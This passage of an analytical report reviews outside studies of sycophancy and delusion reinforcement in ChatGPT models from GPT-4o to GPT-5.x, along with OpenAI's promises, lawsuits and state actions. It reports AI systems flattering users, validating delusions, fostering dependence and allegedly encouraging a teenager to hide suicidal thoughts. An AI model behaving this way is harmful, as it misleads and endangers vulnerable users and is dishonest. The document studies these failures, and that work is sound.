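That range covers models from several companies, so it doesn't give a rate for ChatGPT. Digital Trends says Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence, but gives no numbers. Transluce tested models from July 2026 or earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT switched to a newer version of Sol on 6 August, while the July version stayed in OpenAI's coding and work products. Transluce's finding is therefore about an earlier version of Sol than the one ChatGPT switched to.

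Transluce relied on the companies it was assessing for some of its data and access. OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymised patterns from real chats, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies and released the transcripts, so other researchers can regrade the conversations.

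### Real conversations that went wrong

Simulated users may not behave like people in a crisis. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, and had each model write its own reply to every user message. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the replies showed any of 16 behaviours, grouped into categories.

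| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did better in all four categories, but this only brought its sycophancy rate back to about the level of GPT-4 Turbo, a model older than GPT-4o. For delusions, GPT-5.4 did improve on GPT-4 Turbo, with about half that model's rate of 32.3%.

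The study also shows how the choice of baseline can exaggerate progress. In the original chat logs, 62.2% of the chatbots' replies were sycophantic. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but it scored only 35.5% when the researchers reran it on the same conversations. They had picked these conversations because the original replies were harmful, so new replies were likely to look better even from the same model. GPT-5.4 scored about 41 percentage points lower than the original logs, but only about 14 points lower than the GPT-4o rerun.

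OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. Moore and colleagues released the code for their tests and warn that a good score doesn't mean a model is clinically safe.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 inside ChatGPT

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and also in ChatGPT itself, which most researchers avoid because it is slow. Another language model, Kimi K2, played an impressionable user interested in subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs and grand scientific theories. For the ChatGPT tests, research assistants copied its messages into the chat window by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every conversation.

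In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice). GPT-5 still averaged a sycophancy score of nearly 1 per answer, even though OpenAI had trained it against flattery, and it was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. Graders weighted each sycophantic act from 1 to 3 by strength, so this score could mean mild praise in almost every answer or strong praise in about a third of them.

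GPT-5 was also better at judging when to suggest outside help. The two models suggested it about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly early in a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the user's situation got worse.

eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes how a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist tested GPT-5 by role-playing patients and found that it often encouraged the delusions they acted out. When one claimed to be "the next Einstein" and to have discovered something called "Digitospirit", ChatGPT offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. These examples don't rule out that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o, but they show that it could still fail badly.

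### Results by form of sycophancy

Most of the studies above deal with delusions, which are a small part of what people mean by sycophancy. Researchers have standard tests for the more ordinary forms:

- **Caving under pushback.** *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a test with the challenge "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." SycEval uses four increasingly strong rebuttals, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists as a simple objection, an appeal to the speaker's credibility, a justification and a citation.
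- **Mirroring opinions.** The tester states a view on a subjective question and counts how often the model agrees.
- **Social sycophancy.** ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, including posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. It counts answers that validate the user's emotions, avoid giving clear guidance, or accept a questionable premise.

The outside results cover these forms unevenly:

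| Form | GPT-4o | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions, real chat logs | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) | Moore and colleagues |
| Risky answers to a delusional user, scored 0 to 3 | 1.51 | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant) | Nicholls and colleagues |
| Calling the user's ideas hugely significant | 45.1% | 6.7% (GPT-5.4) | Moore and colleagues |
| Open praise in ChatGPT | Higher than GPT-5 | Nearly one act per answer (GPT-5) | Kirgis and colleagues |
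| Pushing back on the user in ChatGPT | Rare | More often, but still rare (GPT-5) | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Giving way to pressure on questions with images | Not tested | 18% to 79% (GPT-5.4 Mini) | *Talked Out of the Truth* |

The last row comes from *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that can handle images as well as text. GPT-5.4 Mini's sycophancy rate depended heavily on the kind of pressure. In single-turn tests, it was 17.9% in the "conviction" condition and 78.9% in the "statement" condition. The study didn't include GPT-4o, and Mini is smaller than the main GPT-5.4 model, so the result can't show whether ChatGPT improved. It does show that a fairly recent OpenAI model could still give way often, and that an overall rate can obscure large differences between types of pressure.

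OpenAI's later models have improved most on the most dangerous form of sycophancy. That is the right priority, but the improvement doesn't mean ChatGPT now gives honest feedback on a business plan or a short story.

Anthropic and OpenAI also published tests of each other's models in August 2025. The companies are competitors, and each knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, which could have made either company harsher or more lenient. Anthropic found some sycophancy in nearly all the models it tested from both companies. It tested GPT-4o but not GPT-5, so its results can't show whether GPT-5 was less sycophantic.

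### Why the results differ

Testing through the API can exaggerate the improvement that ChatGPT users saw. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high on negative behaviours through the API as it did in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored lower through the API, by a smaller margin. If GPT-5 in ChatGPT scores 1, then GPT-4o scores about 3 in ChatGPT and nearly 6 through the API. A researcher who used only the API would therefore find at least a sixfold improvement, compared with about threefold in ChatGPT.

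The other three comparisons with GPT-4o all tested it through the API. Transluce had to because OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It also compared newer models in the apps and the API, and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners pointing to crisis resources.

ChatGPT's memory might also affect sycophancy, but neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues tested it. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. An improvement in a fresh chat may not carry over to chats with a user whose beliefs ChatGPT has been storing for months.

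Studies also disagree about how conversation length affects the models. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer when given more of the conversation with Lee. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and was less likely to discourage violence when given more earlier messages. In their analysis, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, but the effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from chance.

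The studies' designs may explain the difference. Lee's delusions get more extreme as his conversation goes on, so a model given the whole conversation also gets much clearer signs of illness. Moore and colleagues kept the end of each conversation the same and added older messages before it, which made it longer without making the danger more obvious. If this explains the difference, newer models may have become better at recognising an obvious crisis but still be vulnerable to gradual persuasion.

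Results also depend on the simulated user. In *AI induced psychosis*, Hua (2025) notes that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test in which Kimi K2 plays a curious, overeager "seeker", but quite well with characters Hua wrote. Kirgis and colleagues took their scenarios and most of their method from Spiral-Bench, so their results may reflect how ChatGPT treats seekers more than how it treats other users, such as someone who is angry with a partner.

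Random mistakes by automated graders usually make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rate falls from 50% to 10%, the measured rate falls only from 45% to 17%. The grader would exaggerate the improvement only if it were less likely to flag equally sycophantic answers from the newer model, for instance because that model's flattery is harder to recognise.

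This is a reasonable worry when one OpenAI model grades another, as in Moore and colleagues' study. Their grading method matched human judgements 77.9% of the time. Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two people who graded each conversation agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviours. The main results were still the same with either person's grades or with GPT-5's.

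AI graders are better at measuring how sycophantic an answer is than at identifying the kind of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 5,000 answers, and their scores for overall sycophancy had a correlation of 0.95. When sorting the answers into five groups, each chose the right group only about 58% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Differences between kinds of sycophancy are therefore less certain than differences in overall sycophancy.

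A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-5's API results from mid-August 2025 with their own from early October. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, though the API model's name was the same. A likely cause is OpenAI's 3 October update, which was meant to improve responses to people in distress. The change supports OpenAI's claim that the update worked. It also makes studies of "GPT-5" hard to interpret unless they say when the model was tested.

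### Has sycophancy become rarer or just subtler?

In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* noted that Reddit users were divided over whether ChatGPT still flatters them. The writer asked whether sycophancy had declined or was "just harder to spot", and tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter her, but her informal test can't settle the question.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy has become subtler. In Moore and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 was far less likely than GPT-4o to call a user's ideas hugely significant, but more likely to summarise the user's words back to them (30.0% of answers, up from 21.7%). Therapists do this too, and it can be harmless. But a neat summary of a delusion can make it sound more coherent, even if the model doesn't praise it.

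Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that in Transluce's tests, helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same answer. For example, a model might urge a user to seek support and then write the suicide-themed story the user asked for. A grader who checked only whether the model recommended help would pass that answer. This is still an improvement, because older models were more likely to write the harmful material without recommending help.

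Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from validation of delusions and found that the two did not consistently rise and fall together. The 2024 version of GPT-4o was the least warm of their five models and only mildly flattering, but it strongly validated Lee's delusions. Tone is therefore a poor guide, since a model that has stopped gushing over users could still validate their delusions.

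However, GPT-5.2 rarely accepted the delusion in their tests, and their coders looked for acceptance even when the model expressed it soberly. Subtle sycophancy therefore also became rarer in conversations like Lee's, which doesn't fit the claim that sycophancy has only become subtler.

For everyday advice, the question is still open. One way to answer it would be to show a model the same weak plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask for a rating out of 10. An honest model should give both the same rating. The numbers below are invented:

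| Model | Answers with open praise | Stranger's plan | User's own plan | Extra points for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| New model, if sycophancy is rarer | 10% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| New model, if sycophancy is subtler | 10% | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Both new models would seem less flattering in conversation, and a test that counted compliments would score them the same. Only the difference between the two ratings shows whether the model still favours the user. Researchers would need to run this comparison on old and new models in ChatGPT, with memory on and at different personality settings. ELEPHANT's measure of whether a model accepts a questionable premise could provide similar evidence.

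### What lower scores reveal about launches

Lower sycophancy scores don't show that OpenAI has become stricter about what it releases, because better training could also lower them. Suppose one candidate model in five is too sycophantic and OpenAI releases every candidate. If better training cuts that share to one in twenty, users will get far fewer sycophantic models even though OpenAI has blocked none. With its old training, OpenAI could get about the same result by catching three-quarters of the bad candidates in review. Outsiders see only the released models, so they couldn't tell which had happened.

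Better training is the simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement, because OpenAI has said it used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5.

Outside tests are more informative about the launch process when a release does badly. In the Spiral-Bench tests of August 2025, GPT-5 showed far more negative than positive behaviour when used through the API. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. Either its review missed the problem or the company decided to accept it. Accepting it would have been defensible, since GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the same tests and a delay would have kept users on the worse model.

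Outside researchers could better check OpenAI's review by running the same test on every model the day it reaches ChatGPT and looking for models that do worse than their predecessors. Large declines should be rare if the review works, but they could also be rare because the models were trained well. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to test the candidates OpenAI rejected, which aren't available outside the company.

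## Did the promises or outside pressure drive the changes?

OpenAI was already working on sycophancy when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. Their lawsuit therefore can't have prompted that work, but it may help explain why OpenAI then concentrated on teenagers and users in distress and published no further sycophancy scores. Federal and state officials have since questioned OpenAI about its testing, but their inquiries and letters did not make the May 2025 promises legally binding.

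### Which came first?

| Date | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Criticism of the April update | Promised a stricter launch process and more safety work on personal advice |
| 13 June | New York Times article on users drawn into delusions | Told the newspaper it was working on the problem |
| 7 August | – | Released GPT-5, which it had trained against sycophancy |
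| 26 August | Raine lawsuit | Announced plans for parental controls and crisis support |
| September | Warning from two state attorneys general (5th); federal inquiry (11th) | Tested the routing of sensitive messages to other models |
| 3 October | – | Updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to distress |
| November | Request to coordinate eight lawsuits (14th) | Released GPT-5.1, which did worse on some tests of distress and dependence |
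| December | Letter from 42 attorneys general (9th) | Released GPT-5.2, which did better on most of those tests |
| January 2026 | Court hearing on coordinating the lawsuits (30th) | Announced GPT-4o's retirement (29th) |
| June | Lawsuit by Florida | – |
| August | Meta's settlement with states over similar claims | Introduced ChatGPT for Teens |
| October | Lawsuits by eight more states (14th) | – |

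GPT-5 came out 19 days before the Raines sued, and by then OpenAI was already consulting clinicians about emotional dependency. Press coverage could have influenced this work. According to Georgetown Law, a spokeswoman said in the June 2025 New York Times article that OpenAI was "working to understand and reduce" ways ChatGPT might reinforce negative behaviour.

The case for legal pressure is stronger from 26 August, when the Raines sued. That day, OpenAI said it was planning parental controls and exploring ways to connect users in crisis with licensed professionals, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). It released the improved GPT-5 Instant 38 days later, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI would have struggled to recruit that many experts and retrain a model in that time from scratch, so the lawsuit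 more likely sped up or enlarged an existing project than created one.

The timing is weak evidence that outside pressure drove the changes, because OpenAI was under so much pressure that any given step would probably have come soon after some of it anyway. The table lists five outside events from 26 August to 9 December 2025. A safety measure announced on a random day in that period would have had about a two-in-three chance of coming within 30 days after one of them.

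GPT-4o's retirement shows how hard it is to tell whether outside pressure drove a change. OpenAI announced the retirement one day before the hearing on the lawsuits, so it looks like a response to them. But OpenAI was already phasing the model out, having told developers in November that it would remove the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its API. That notice came four days after lawyers asked to coordinate their cases, so it may also have been a response to the lawsuits.

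GPT-5.1 is the best evidence that outside pressure had a limited effect. OpenAI released it despite its weaker results on emotional reliance, while facing a wrongful-death suit and a federal inquiry.

### What do the lawsuits allege?

The Raine case concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before that update began rolling out. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. They blame several features of GPT-4o's design, including its memory, its humanlike expressions of empathy and its "heightened sycophancy".

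Their complaint about testing concerns GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. They allege that Sam Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If this is true, OpenAI overrode internal objections to GPT-4o about a year before it launched the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts.

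However, the family's lawyers take the one-week figure from press reports. They also claim that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental-health crises, but only "on information and belief", which means the family believes it without direct knowledge.

The Raines also criticise OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The family calls this a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower. In its first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

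The Raines see these changes as an attempt to keep people talking. OpenAI could reply that a flat refusal may leave someone in crisis feeling rejected, and that the February revision still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI also told its models in that revision not to be sycophantic.

The Raines also infer from OpenAI's own scores that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts and had missed what could go wrong over time. GPT-4o had scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but in the GPT-5 system card it scored 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The conversations were probably also harder than the single prompts, so length may explain only part of the drop. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long exchanges.

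The request to coordinate the lawsuits covered eight cases. Five included wrongful-death claims, and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four, the plaintiffs cited California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide and argued that breaking it would count as negligence.

Sources differ on whether the California court then combined 12 or 13 cases. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal counted at least 13 suits over GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) refers to dozens of private suits, so the total for all of OpenAI's products is higher.

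Plaintiffs have also used OpenAI's apology for the April update against the company. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had skewed towards responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing the version it had just withdrawn, so the admission is weaker evidence about GPT-4o at other times.

### OpenAI's defence and the evidence so far

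OpenAI first offered the Raines condolences and said it was reviewing their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Even if it had, ChatGPT could still have caused harm, because a chatbot can recommend help early in a conversation and encourage a dangerous plan later.

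OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a "software based service". Product liability law covers products, not services, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls the argument decisive if a court accepts it. That may be an overstatement, since the Raines also sue for negligence, which doesn't necessarily depend on ChatGPT being a product. In a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. Courts have yet to settle how far free-speech rights protect a chatbot's answers.

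On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled against OpenAI on a procedural question. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI objected to a federal suit on behalf of his estate because a state suit on behalf of his mother's estate was already under way. Seeborg let both suits continue because a finding on what caused her death would not necessarily settle what caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither this ruling nor the order coordinating the California cases decided whether ChatGPT had caused a death.

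The Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, though other AI models were involved in some of the cases. These associations do not prove causation. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average, about 50,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Transcripts are better evidence than a count of deaths because they record what ChatGPT told someone before their death, but a court would still have to judge what that person would have done without it.

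### Did officials turn the promises into duties?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots for negative effects before and after release. It was particularly concerned about children and teenagers, and also asked how the companies make money from user engagement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) dates the orders to 11 September 2025. OpenAI had to answer, but the orders did not require it to run a test or delay a launch. The FTC issued them under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

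Six days earlier, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to OpenAI with "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for young people. They had unusual leverage because they can regulate nonprofits such as OpenAI, as AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) explains.

The official demand closest to OpenAI's own promises came in December. In a letter to OpenAI and 12 other companies, state attorneys general (2025) demanded action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited OpenAI's May explanation and borrowed some of its wording for their definition of sycophancy. But they asked for more than OpenAI had offered:

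| What the attorneys general wanted | What OpenAI had promised in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tests for harmful sycophancy before release | Sycophancy evaluations in the launch process |
| A public commitment to release the results before launch | Nothing about publishing results |
| Recall procedures for models with dangerous outputs | No recall rule, though OpenAI had just withdrawn an update |
| Safety decisions separate from revenue | Blocked launches over behaviour, even when A/B tests look good |
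| Named executives responsible for sycophancy | No named decision-maker |
| Independent audits and outside evaluation before release | No outside check |
| Direct notice to users exposed to harmful answers | Notice of updates and their known limitations |

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* says the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. The signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law. However, Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* says joint letters like this have no legal force. They mainly serve to put companies on notice, which can strengthen a later lawsuit.

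Florida sued OpenAI six months later, and eight more states sued in October 2026. Six of the nine had signed the letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed successive releases without enough safety testing, and they treat sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to increase engagement and dependence. They cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of what they call a false appearance of safety.

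A voluntary promise can carry legal weight without a new law, because a state can argue that a company deceived consumers if it reassured them with a promise it didn't keep. States could make this argument about the May 2025 promises too, though the vague ones would be hard to use because OpenAI could claim it had met them. The risk of being sued might also lead companies to promise less.

The eight states want courts to change how ChatGPT operates, particularly with young users, and to award penalties and damages, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Such an order or a settlement could require OpenAI to test for sycophancy. Newsroom America reports that states had won $942 million from Meta with a similar consumer-protection strategy.

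OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep improving them with experts. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The policy it had published in May 2026 to meet its existing legal duties sets no limit on sycophancy.

### Pressure inside the company

OpenAI still needed to grow after the rollback. The Decoder reports that people credited GPT-4o with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. It also cites the November 2025 New York Times investigation, which reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared an internal "Code Orange" over unprecedented competitive pressure.

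OpenAI's stated goal of long-term retention can give it a reason to make its models more honest, since some users find flattery annoying and others leave if they get bad advice. But it can also give OpenAI a reason to foster the kind of attachment that many people formed to GPT-4o.

The best-documented departures of safety staff came before the promises. Georgetown Law notes that in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, and that nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of such systems reportedly left in the following months. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In an April 2025 interview quoted by the Raines' lawyers, Altman attributed the departures to differing views on AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record. He said the company learned to build safe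 systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

These departures are weak evidence about what happened to OpenAI's promises, because the researchers left before the company made them and most probably weren't working on ChatGPT's tone. The departures do suggest that OpenAI had fewer senior people willing to argue for delay when it reviewed the April update.

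OpenAI also reorganised its model behaviour team in 2025, which had reportedly warned against releasing the April update. The team's members could correct flattery earlier if the change brought them closer to the engineers who train the models. But they may find it harder to object to a launch if they now answer to managers who must also deliver a model on time.

### Two readings of the evidence

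OpenAI may have started the work to keep its promises, then sped it up under outside pressure. The progression from the May promise about personal advice to GPT-5 and then the October mental-health tests is consistent with steady progress on a problem OpenAI had already recognised. In that case, the lawsuit would have led OpenAI to treat the work as more urgent and spend more on it.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have let its work on ordinary sycophancy lapse and replaced it with safeguards against the harms it was being sued over. The Raines had asked for age verification, parental consent and controls, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI soon planned parental controls and later built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Over the same period, it stopped publishing a sycophancy score and never announced an alpha phase in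 its release notes.

Neither reading explains everything. The first fits the mental-health work better, because it clearly began before the Raines sued. The second fits OpenAI's treatment of everyday flattery. National Law Review observes that the coordinated California cases have nothing to do with bad business advice, so they gave OpenAI little reason to measure whether ChatGPT praised weak business plans. The eight state suits also mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking, but they came too late to affect the models OpenAI had already released.

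OpenAI might also have changed its priorities without any legal threat. Once clinicians and user reports had shown that the worst harm was to people in crisis, a responsible company would have worked on that first. Customers influenced some changes more than lawyers did. OpenAI added most of its warmth settings after users complained about losing GPT-4o, and the deaths gave it no reason to let people make ChatGPT more enthusiastic.

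Dated internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI had assigned staff and set a deadline for its October update before 26 August, the Raine lawsuit probably changed little about it. A sudden increase in staff the following week would suggest that the lawsuit did affect the update. Plaintiffs can ask courts to make OpenAI hand over these records and the notes of the testers who reviewed the April update.
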